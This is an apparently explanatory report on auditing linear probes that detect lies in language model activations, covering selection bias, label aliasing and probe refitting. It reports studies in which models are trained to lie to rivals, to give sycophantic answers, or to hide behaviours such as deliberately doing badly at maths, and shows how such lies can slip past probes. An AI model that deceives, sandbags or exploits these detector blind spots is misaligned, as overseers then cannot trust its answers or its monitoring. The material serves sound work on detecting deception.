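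Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* that adding λ is generally the wrong correction for nonlinear models such as logistic regression. They start instead from a method that keeps the logistic form for the label and averages the joint likelihood over random draws of the shared error.

Chawla and Karakoulas (2005), in *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data*, tested the linked probits as a classifier. They mention a situation much like probe building, in which someone decides subjectively which web pages to label for relevance. The linked probits beat an ordinary probit on all three of their datasets with biased selection. Selection depended on the label in only one of these, a charity mailing with known outcomes for 4,843 people who responded and none for 90,569 who did not. On that dataset, the linked probits did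 best of all the methods, and a reweighting method that assumed ignorable selection failed. A result from one dataset gives little support for using the model on activations.

### Using the model on a probe

No published probing study appears to have used Heckman's model or its binary version. Researchers more often analyse only the cases that pass a filter. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for example, uses hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of its tasks includes only responses that contain an identifier from a catalogue of cyberattack techniques or software weaknesses, and the model must not have copied that identifier from the prompt. The study reads activations at the identifier's tokens and does not fill in missing activations.

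That is a reasonable rule for defining a site, but the model may be wrong more or less often in responses without an identifier than in those with one. A selection model for this study would need an input available for every question, such as the activation at the end of the prompt. It could not use activations at the identifier, because the excluded responses don't contain one.

To use the linked probits, an auditor needs the recorded variables for all candidate cases, an indicator of which ones entered the training set, and a valid z. The fitted model estimates the share of lies at given activations in the whole pool, not just in the training set. If that corrected share matches the target labels, selection alone can explain the changed relation between activations and labels. If it doesn't match, either the relation itself has changed or the selection model is wrong.

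The auditor can't put 8,192 coordinates into a probit with a few hundred labels because the two classes would be perfectly separable. The likelihood would then have no maximum, and ρ would have no meaningful estimate. It is more realistic to use the existing probe's score as x, on cases held out from its training, along with a few recorded variables such as topic and length. This tests whether selection explains a change in what the score means, but not whether a better probe exists.

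More flexible outcome models can absorb the correction. The neural network in Howe's joint version did so unless Howe held ρ at 0 for the first 100 of 1,500 training passes. One fit without this precaution estimated ρ as 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. The two-step version did not need this precaution.

### Where an auditor might find a selection variable

Howe suggests looking at which annotator or batch a case came from, and at any randomness in the rule for acquiring data. Either could fail in ways the training data would not reveal.

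| Candidate | When it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling quota | A lottery sets how many replies reviewers label each week | Managers raise the quota after an incident, when lies are more common, or reviewers in a hurry make more mistakes |
| Annotator assignment | Replies go to reviewers at random, and some reviewers pass on more of them for labelling | The same reviewer also decides the label and has a stricter idea of lying, or experienced reviewers get the hard cases |
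| Batch | Staff shortages leave some batches less fully labelled than others | Batches differ in model version, topic or prompt template |

The annotator problem is fairly easy to prevent in new data. One person can decide whether a reply enters the training set while another, who doesn't know who chose it, assigns the label. For existing data, the auditor can have a separate panel label a random sample of the pool. If the share of lies among replies with the same x varies with z, then z isn't valid.

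The method depends on comparing cases that have the same activation but different values of z. If each batch used its own prompt template, the activation reveals the batch, and the auditor can't find such cases. Using the probe's score instead of the full activation may make the comparison possible again, but batches that shift the score will still overlap poorly.

Requiring reviewers to label randomly chosen individual cases is more useful than any of these. If reviewers must label a random 5% of 10,000 replies, whatever they think of them, those 500 labels form an unbiased sample. The auditor can use them directly and may not need a selection model.

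### What "unrecorded" means when the text is available

Probing seems to leave little room for unrecorded causes. Kramár and colleagues compute their activations by passing the text through the model once, so anyone with the text and the model can recompute them. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that an activation at the last token almost always identifies the text that produced it. If the text also determines the label, then in principle the full activation does too.

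Selection may still depend on information outside the text. A reviewer might know that a user complained, that an account had a history of abuse, or that a tool call returned a different result from the one the model reported. If that knowledge affected which replies the reviewer kept, and is related to whether a reply was a lie, the activation can't account for the selection.

A probe on the last token of the prompt reads an activation computed before the model writes its reply. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to an honest reply or a lie, so reviewers who read the replies before choosing which ones to label are using information that the activation doesn't contain.

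The text may instead contain the relevant information in a form that the allowed probes can't use. For example, a reviewer may notice a contradiction between two distant sentences that a linear probe effectively can't detect from activations averaged over all the tokens. Heckman's model fits this situation poorly because it assumes that ε has the same distribution at every x, and information that a linear probe has missed is likely to vary with the activation. An auditor could first try a richer family of probes or another site. If the selection problem disappears, a selection model was the wrong choice.

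### Bounds without a selection model

An auditor with no convincing z can still calculate what the missing labels allow. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that if an outcome has known limits, so does its average, even when nothing is known about the selection. Suppose the auditor has labels for 80% of cases, and the probe is right on 90% of those. At worst it is wrong on every unlabelled case, and at best it is right on all of them:

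- Lowest accuracy: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 72%
- Highest accuracy: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 92%

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that for any yes-or-no outcome, the width of this range equals the share of missing labels. For a rating scale with M consecutive levels, the width is M − 1 times that share, according to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026). For example, if 20% of deception ratings on a four-level scale from 0 to 3 were missing, the range for the average score would be 0.6 points wide.

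Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes this uncertainty from sampling error, which the auditor has to add at both ends of the range. It also argues against treating identification as all or nothing, since a range can be enough for a decision. With the figures above, an auditor who requires 70% accuracy can pass the probe and one who requires 95% can fail it, but at 85% the decision depends on the missing labels.

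Worst-case bounds are usually criticized as too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered them for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. If a probe's builders labelled only 5% of a log, the bounds would be 95 percentage points apart. The bounds are much more useful when a filter removed only a small share of the cases.

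The same arithmetic can sometimes show that the relation between activations and labels has changed. In the example of 500 replies with nearly the same activation, 78 are known lies, and the share of lies could be anywhere from 78/500 = 15.6% to 478/500 = 95.6%. If half the target replies at that activation are lies, selection could explain the whole difference.

If reviewers had labelled 400 of the 500 replies and found 312 lies, again 78%, the range would be 62.4% to 82.4%, which excludes 50%. If the labelling rule is the same in both settings, at least 12.4 points of the change would be real, however the reviewers chose their cases. Any probe's error rates on those two groups of replies would then add up to at least 12.4 points.

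A valid z can also narrow the bounds without any assumption about normal errors. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives a method that calculates bounds at each value of z and keeps only the range they share. Suppose a lottery divides replies into two batches. Reviewers label 80% of the first batch, and the probe is right on 90% of those, so its accuracy on the whole batch is between 72% and 92%. They label 70% of the second batch, and the probe is right on 80% of those, so the bounds are 56% and 86%. Both batches come from the same pool, so the true accuracy must lie between 72% and 86%. If the two ranges didn't overlap, and chance couldn't explain the gap, the auditor would know that z was invalid.

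AUROC needs a different calculation because it compares pairs of cases. The auditor ranks all the cases, labelled and unlabelled, by probe score. To find the lowest possible AUROC, the auditor labels the m lowest-scoring unlabelled cases as lies and the other unlabelled cases as honest, calculates AUROC for every value of m, and keeps the smallest result. To find the highest, the auditor labels the m highest-scoring unlabelled cases as lies instead and keeps the largest result.

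### How strong selection would have to be

Worst-case bounds allow for implausibly extreme selection. A sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong the selection would have to be to overturn the verdict. Cook and colleagues do this by fixing ρ at several values and refitting the rest of the model at each. Their commands work for numerical and binary outcomes and step ρ from −0.9 to 0.9 by default.

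In the original example, reviewers labelled 20% of the replies and 78% of those were lies. The linked probits then imply these shares of lies among all 500:

| Correlation ρ | Share of lies in the whole pool |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 92% |
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 32% |

If 50% of the target replies at this activation are lies, the tipping point is ρ = 0.5. A smaller correlation leaves some of the difference unexplained, which would suggest that the relation between activations and labels has changed. Cook and colleagues warn that without a valid z, the auditor shouldn't treat the ρ with the highest likelihood as an estimate. With a valid z, stepping through values of ρ is a useful check, because the likelihood can have several peaks and software sometimes stops at the wrong one.

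A correlation between two unobserved errors is hard to judge, so the auditor should also report the tipping point as a ratio of selection chances. The odds of a lie are 78/22, or about 3.5, among the labelled replies, but only 1 in the target. For selection alone to explain this difference, a lie must have been about 3.5 times as likely to enter the training set as an honest reply with the same activation. This ratio doesn't depend on the table's assumption that the errors are normally distributed. A ratio that large would be quite plausible if reviewers worked from user complaints, and much less so if they picked replies by date.

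If the builders kept the rejected replies, the auditor can test this directly. If selection explains the whole difference, 172 of the 400 unlabelled replies (43%) are lies. If selection is ignorable, the share should be about 78%. A random sample of 50 rejected replies would contain about 22 lies in the first case and 39 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

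## Testing whether the probe learned a different property that matched its labels

A selection model corrects for which cases entered the training set, but not for aliasing, in which a second property has the same value as the label in every training example. Aliasing can reverse a probe's ranking of the target cases even if the training cases are a random sample with perfect labels.

### The secret-bit game

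Jayabahu designed the secret-bit game, in which a model should tell an ally the true value and give a rival the opposite one, to study aliasing. In the main version, the user also sets a code for the reply, such as K for 1 and L for 0, and the code changes on every trial. With that code and a true bit of 1, the labels are:

| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
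| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Model's actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The true bit t and the prescribed answer a are equal on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so training on ally trials gives the same probe whether the labels are t or a.

On rival trials, a = 1 − t. Measuring the probe's AUROC against a instead of t swaps the positives and the negatives, so

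AUROC against a = 1 − AUROC against t

A probe that scores 0.006 at reading the truth therefore scores 0.994 at reading the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked this identity at 751 combinations of run and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The algebra guarantees this, so the check only tests the code.

More ally data can't resolve the ambiguity, because the true bit t and the prescribed answer a are equal on the new trials too. For example, suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first is +c when t is 1 and −c when t is 0, and the second is +d when a is 1 and −d when a is 0. A difference-of-means probe trained on ally trials gets weights of 2c and 2d. On rival trials the two coordinates have opposite signs, so the score is 2(c² − d²) when t is 1 and −2(c² − d²) when t is 0. The probe therefore ranks rival trials perfectly if c is larger than d and perfectly backwards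 if d is larger, and adding ally trials changes neither c nor d.

### Training on both roles

In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both roles, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the truth at that site, though someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it.

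Four other reward-trained models that lied to rivals on at least 99.6% of trials showed the same contrast. They included versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Their ally-trained probes scored between 0.000 and 0.056, while the probes trained on both roles scored 1.000.

Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. In two other reward-trained models, the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Each model gave every rival the same answer regardless of the true bit, so they lied to rivals 46.5% and 53.5% of the time. An auditor should calculate the rate of lying separately for each true value, since the overall rate alone looks like occasional deception.

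The probe's accuracy can also depend on the layer. In one of the three main runs, the ally-trained probe was accurate in the middle layers, but its accuracy fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. One plausible reason is that the prescribed answer takes up more of the activation as the model gets closer to producing its reply, so d overtakes c.

The comparison between the two kinds of probe has several limits:

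- The probes trained on both roles had 700 examples and the ally-trained probes had about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from separating the labels.
- Training on both roles requires labelled cases from the deceptive setting, which an auditor may not have.
- The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input. (Steering along its direction also had almost no effect on this model's answers.)
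- Jayabahu didn't keep the scores of the probes trained on both roles for held-out ally trials. Calling the fault probe-side requires a single probe that works in both settings. These probes probably do, since their training included correctly labelled ally trials, but the records don't confirm it.

### A bit the model has to work out

Jayabahu addressed the copying problem with prompts that never state the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more than", and either queue can be longer. The bit therefore depends on the combination of which queue is longer and which rule applies. No linear function of those two facts alone always gives the right answer.

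In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both roles could read the inferred bit only in layers deeper than 16, while such probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. This makes simple copying unlikely. The probe might still have been doing the comparison itself, so Jayabahu trained a separate probe for each of the two facts being compared. Both scored 1.000 at layers 8 and 16, where the probe for the inferred bit scored only 0.442 and 0.530. A linear probe evidently could not work out the bit from the two facts alone, so the model had probably combined them by the deeper layers. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

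Reversal was milder in this version. Ally-trained probes fell to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B, both at layer 40. The models were also worse at the game: Gemma lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly, while Qwen2.5-14B lied on 63.9% and answered 86.3% correctly. Reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to train a model to lie about an inferred bit only to rivals. The near-zero scores are therefore established only for a bit that the prompt states.

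Jayabahu deliberately created a second case of aliasing by training the probe only on the "more than" rule, so that the bit always matched which quantity was larger. The resulting probe scored 1.000 at layer 8. On prompts with the opposite rule, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, so at those layers it was clearly reading the sizes of the quantities.

### Affirmative and negated statements

An earlier example of aliasing comes from probes trained on simple facts. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) examines why classifiers trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" fail on negated statements such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Affirmative statements of this kind are true exactly when they pair a country with its capital, but in negated statements truth and correct pairing are opposites, like the true bit and the prescribed answer on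 rival trials.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to separate the two labels. Each fact appears in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated. Subtracting average activations gives a truth direction for each kind of sentence:

- Affirmative: t_A = μ(affirmative, true) − μ(affirmative, false)
- Negated: t_N = μ(negated, true) − μ(negated, false)

The directions t_A and t_N separate true from false statements among affirmative and negated sentences, respectively. Their sum, t_A + t_N, points along a general truth direction. Their difference, t_A − t_N, points along a polarity direction, on which true and false statements switch sides when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_A, which is half the sum plus half the difference. On negated statements, the polarity component therefore counteracts the general truth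 component.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in several models. Their classifier, which learns both directions from labelled statements, was 94% accurate on simple statements. It was also about 95% accurate at detecting lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In an online discussion of the paper, Kretschmar asked whether the general direction might itself be a mixture, for example of truth and a feature that reverses in French text. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change of setting.

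The effect of negation also varies by layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 through layer 10. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

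### Correct answers that the model rejects

In the secret-bit game, an auditor can list the rival labels because the experimenter wrote the rules. The model's own judgement of an answer is a less obvious rival. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that correct answers are usually also the ones the model judges correct. A probe trained to detect correct answers may therefore have learned to detect answers the model judges correct.

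Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. After choosing one of each at random, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, and kept only pairs in which it gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. This produces four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
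|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the question about its correctness. Lu calculates two directions from the average activation in each cell:

- Judgement: w_J = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2
- Correctness: w_C = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction a builder would get from examples in which correctness and judgement always agree. The two labels conflict in cells B and C, so a probe that reads correctness should rank B above C, and one that reads the model's judgement should do the reverse. In Lu's model of the activations, the mixed direction follows whichever component is larger, just as the secret-bit example depends on whether c² or d² is larger.

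Lu first computed directions as the difference of means between correct and wrong answers, without using the judgement labels. In each of four models, Lu tested a direction from maths problems on questions about which actor played a role, and a direction from the actor questions on maths problems. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874.

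Separating the two components gave the results below. Each figure is an AUROC that measures how well a direction ranks examples by its own label, computed on cells B and C in the new subject and averaged over middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
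| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

Only the judgement direction transferred, and it did so every time. The pattern held on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, where all 16 judgement scores were above 0.5 and all 16 correctness scores were below it. It also mostly held after adjustments for how likely the model was to produce each answer.

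The correctness scores are oddly below chance instead of near it. Correctness and judgement are opposites in cells B and C, so these scores mean that the supposed correctness direction ranked answers partly by judgement. This may be because Lu's yes-or-no split leaves some differences in confidence within each cell. If the model endorses correct answers more firmly than wrong ones, w_C will contain some judgement too. However, Lu found the same pattern at other confidence thresholds, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

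These results don't show that the model is at fault. Lu tested only directions computed from class averages, and a different probe trained on all four cells might read correctness well. Within maths, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness direction ranked the conflicts better than chance. The sample is also unusual because it includes only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, with confident judgements both times. If the auditor wants to know what the model believes, a probe that follows the model's judgement may be better.

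### Designing cases where the labels disagree

An auditor can look for other properties the probe may have learned by checking the record of how the builders made the training set. Any property that varies with the label is a candidate. The table lists some that researchers have tested.

| Rival label | Why it matches truth in training | Cases where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed answer | The task always calls for the truth | Prompts that call for a false answer |
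| Output symbol | The same letter or digit always stands for "true" | A code that changes on every trial |
| Words that belong together | Every statement is affirmative | Negated statements |
| Likelihood | The model usually finds true answers more likely | Earlier examples in the prompt where a scoring rule rewards wrong answers |
| Following instructions | The correct answer never breaks an instruction | Correct answers in the wrong kind of brackets |
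| A character's belief | The character the model plays has no false beliefs | A character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| The model's own judgement | The model endorses most correct answers | Correct answers it rejects and wrong answers it endorses |

The next step is to measure how often each rival agrees with the intended label. For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives a formula that needs no activations. If the model lies at rate d_H under the honest instruction and d_D under the deceptive one, and both appear equally often, the instruction matches actual lying in a share

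[(1 − d_H) + d_D] / 2

of the cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% and 68.8% of such cases under one pair of instructions, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B followed the same pair perfectly, so its labels agreed every time and no amount of data from that setup could separate them.

The more often the labels agree, the more cases the auditor has to collect. Finding 50 disagreements takes about 1,000 cases if the labels agree 95% of the time and about 5,000 if they agree 99% of the time. Even with 50 disagreements, 25 in each class, a probe that only guesses will score between 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of samples. Lu's results were inconclusive in one check on MMLU, where two of the models had rejected only 13 and 4 correct answers. Writing cases where the labels disagree is usually easier than waiting for them to turn up.

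The auditor then scores the frozen probe on the conflict cases, because retraining it for each prompt can itself create differences. If the two labels are exact opposites on these cases, one AUROC shows how well the probe tracks each of them. A score near 1 against the intended label means this rival doesn't explain the failure, and a score near 0 means the probe tracks the rival or something else that matches it. A score near 0.5 could mean the probe tracks neither label or a mixture of both.

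An auditor also needs to separate the rival labels from each other. When a model lies on every rival trial, its actual answer is always the prescribed one, so Jayabahu's main result can't distinguish a probe that reads the task's requirements from one that reads the model's upcoming answer. Trials on which the model makes mistakes could distinguish them. Truth and two rivals give eight possible combinations, and an auditor who can't get trials for all eight should at least vary one rival while holding the other constant.

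Besides their test with formatting instructions, von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for likelihood and characters' beliefs. They also asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther. They placed the true and false replies after the same character prompt, so a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. The table gives AUROCs for reading truth in Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Following instructions |
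|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers built the last probe themselves. Its extra training examples are yes-or-no questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer. The researchers supplied both answers and labeled each by whether it was true. The model assigned the wrong answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so in these examples the true answer is both unlikely and against instructions. The probe is linear like the others, so its success is good evidence that the earlier failures came from the training data.

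An auditor should keep some conflict cases out of training, preferably including one entire kind. Replacing old training examples, rather than adding to them, would keep the training set the same size and avoid the main weakness in Jayabahu's comparison. Passing every known test doesn't prove that a probe reads truth. In Gemma 4, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' separate tests but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt. The researchers think another rival label is responsible.

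The intended property should be defined before any of these cases are written, because researchers label similar cases differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even when the model is playing a medieval physician who would believe it. Joshi and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statements as honest, because the role explains them and the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. They also label sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers only, and translations of deceptive lines as honest. Existing deception probes often raised false alarms on their tests. A perfect detector of false statements would fail those tests too, so the false alarms count against a probe only if it is meant to detect an intent to deceive.

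### When nobody has caught the model lying

Labels for truth are often easier to get than labels for lies, so an auditor with no confirmed lies from the target may still be able to test the probe. In the secret-bit game, for example, the experimenter knows the bit whether or not the model lies about it. An auditor can put questions with known answers into the suspicious setting and test whether the probe still ranks true answers above false ones. This works only if the model has learned the answers and processes the test questions as it does the questions the auditor cares about.

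Researchers can also train a model to give false answers in a known context. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They trained probes only on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method scored 0.79 for reading the correct answer. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers with Alice scored 0.87, so the best method closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

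The training data in this experiment also failed to distinguish the correct answer from the model's output, because the two agreed whenever Alice appeared. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance on the training distribution is at least 95% of the best across layers. That rule would have helped with Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, but it would have been a mistake for the affirmative statements that Poulis and colleagues studied, where the probes were nearly perfect at layer 4 and reversed on negations. An auditor who has no cases where the two properties conflict should look at every layer instead of trusting a rule for choosing one.

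Unsupervised methods, which find a direction without truth labels, haven't solved the problem. One method looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It closed 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the examples, including Bob's.

It can also be unclear whether a model trained to lie believes something other than what it says. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed what they were hiding. Two probes and a detector based on word probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. On the trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and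 0.65. Cooney and colleagues describe their check as circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore excludes lies that no method can detect.

Disagreement between layers can at least help an auditor choose which cases to check. Mallen and colleagues recorded the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was on new questions. For supervised probes, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. This method can't determine which layers are right, but an auditor who can check only a few cases by hand should start with the ones it flags.

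## Refitting and freezing probes to see whether the information is still there

Cases where the candidate labels disagree can show what a probe learned, but not whether a better probe was available. An auditor can find that out by comparing three probes. A frozen probe is applied to the target setting with its weights, constant and scaling unchanged. A refitted probe is trained only on labelled target examples. A pooled probe is trained on examples from both the original and target settings, and the auditor scores it on held-out examples from each.

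| Probe | Trained on | What a high score shows | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Source | The source training still works in the target | Whether another direction would have worked |
| Refitted | Target | Some allowed probe can read the target | Whether the property is missing or the fit missed it |
| Pooled | Both | If it is high in both settings, one allowed probe reads both | Whether no such probe exists or the fit missed it |

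The probe is at fault if a single probe of the allowed kind can read both settings. A pooled probe, trained on data from both settings, shows this if it succeeds, and so does a frozen probe that works in both. A refitted probe can't show this, because it doesn't have to work in the source setting.

Jayabahu tested an instructed Gemma-2-9B on prompts about queue lengths, freezing the probe trained only on the "more than" rule and refitting another on the opposite rule. The table gives the AUROCs of these two probes on the opposite rule. Its last column gives the AUROCs of the probe trained on both rules, for prompts with either rule.

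| Layer | Frozen | Refitted | Trained on both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| 28 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At layer 16, the probe trained on both rules was at chance, even though the refitted probe scored well. The refitted probe was almost certainly reading which quantity was larger, which gives the right answer as long as the rule never changes. Someone who saw only the frozen and refitted scores would wrongly conclude that the bit was readable at layer 16 and that the frozen probe pointed the wrong way. On this evidence, the fault at layer 16 lies with the model, at least for linear probes, while by layer 28 one linear probe could read the bit under both rules.

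### Making the comparison fair

The three probes should have the same number of training examples. With 400 labelled examples from each setting, the frozen probe trains on 400 source examples, the refitted probe on 400 target examples, and the pooled probe on 200 of each. The auditor can then train a second pooled probe on all 800 to see how much the extra data helps. Jayabahu's comparison of ally-trained probes with probes trained on both roles lacked this control.

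Each setting also needs the same share of lies. Suppose lies make up 80% of the target examples and 20% of the source examples, with equal numbers from each. A pooled probe that only recognised the setting would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the combined data. Scoring each setting separately exposes this, because the same probe would get 0.5 in both. Separate AUROCs don't show whether the probe needs a different threshold in each setting, so the auditor should also report error rates at one common threshold.

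Randomly splitting examples into training and test sets often makes the test too easy. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, a probe classified whether the model had received an honest or a deceptive instruction. It scored 0.989 to 1.000 when its test examples came from the same episodes of the game as its training examples. When Jayabahu held out whole episodes and whole wordings of the instructions, it scored 0.66 to 0.95. Some of that drop may come from training on 1,260 examples instead of 2,100, and on three wordings instead of five.

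The split mattered even more when Jayabahu used a probe of this kind to tell whether the model had obeyed an instruction to lie. At the final layer, the probe scored 0.736 when the training and test sets shared episodes and 0.365 when the test episodes and wordings were held out, so the easier split made a reversed ranking look useful. An audit should keep every version of an episode, statement or template on the same side of the split. It should also hold out at least one whole template or context from the target, because a pooled probe may have learned a separate rule for each context in its training data.

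### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built their datasets to test how well a truth probe generalizes. Five of the datasets contain true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. To collect sycophantic lies, they recorded how Llama-3.3-70B answered science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switched to the user's preferred answer, which happened only 8.5% of the time. Each lie has a control with the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers the model's original answer.

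In the other kind of lie, called "expectation-inverted", the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a false statement counts as honest and a true one counts as a lie.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on both sets of lies. Probes trained on either set of lies also failed to transfer to the kinds of truth, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies ranked ordinary statements mostly backwards, scoring about 0.28. A linear probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe, so the narrower probes' failures were probe-side under the definition used here.

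The inverted set makes this result more surprising, because the pooled probe has to label a false statement a lie in one context and honest in another. No linear probe could do that if the site held only literal truth and a marker for the context. The site must also hold something else, such as a signal that a statement breaks the user's expectations, or truth encoded along different directions in the two contexts. An auditor who counts every false statement as a lie would give the inverted set the opposite labels and would need a different pooled probe.

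The researchers trained the pooled probe on examples from every domain they tested it on. They used five-fold cross-validation, and the sycophancy set has only four user biographies, so the test gives little evidence of how the probe would handle unfamiliar forms of sycophancy. Pooling presumably also gave the probe more training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

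### Probes that look unrelated but agree

It is tempting to compare two probes by the angle between their weight vectors. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where transfer was excellent. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts, for example. They replaced it with a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine:

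cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Since w_A·Σw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores, the whole expression is simply the correlation between their scores on the test data.

Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and two others each have a variance of 0.01. Probe A has weights (1, 10, 0) and probe B has weights (1, 0, 10). Their ordinary cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01, so they look almost perpendicular. Their weighted cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the coordinates where they differ hardly vary. Real activations have many such coordinates. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

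Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical reason to future work, but a simple case suggests one. If the scores from the target's own probe nearly match the labels, the weighted cosine is close to the correlation between the other probe's scores and the labels. For two equally common Gaussian classes whose centres are d standard deviations apart, that correlation is d/√(d² + 4) and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

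| Separation d | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

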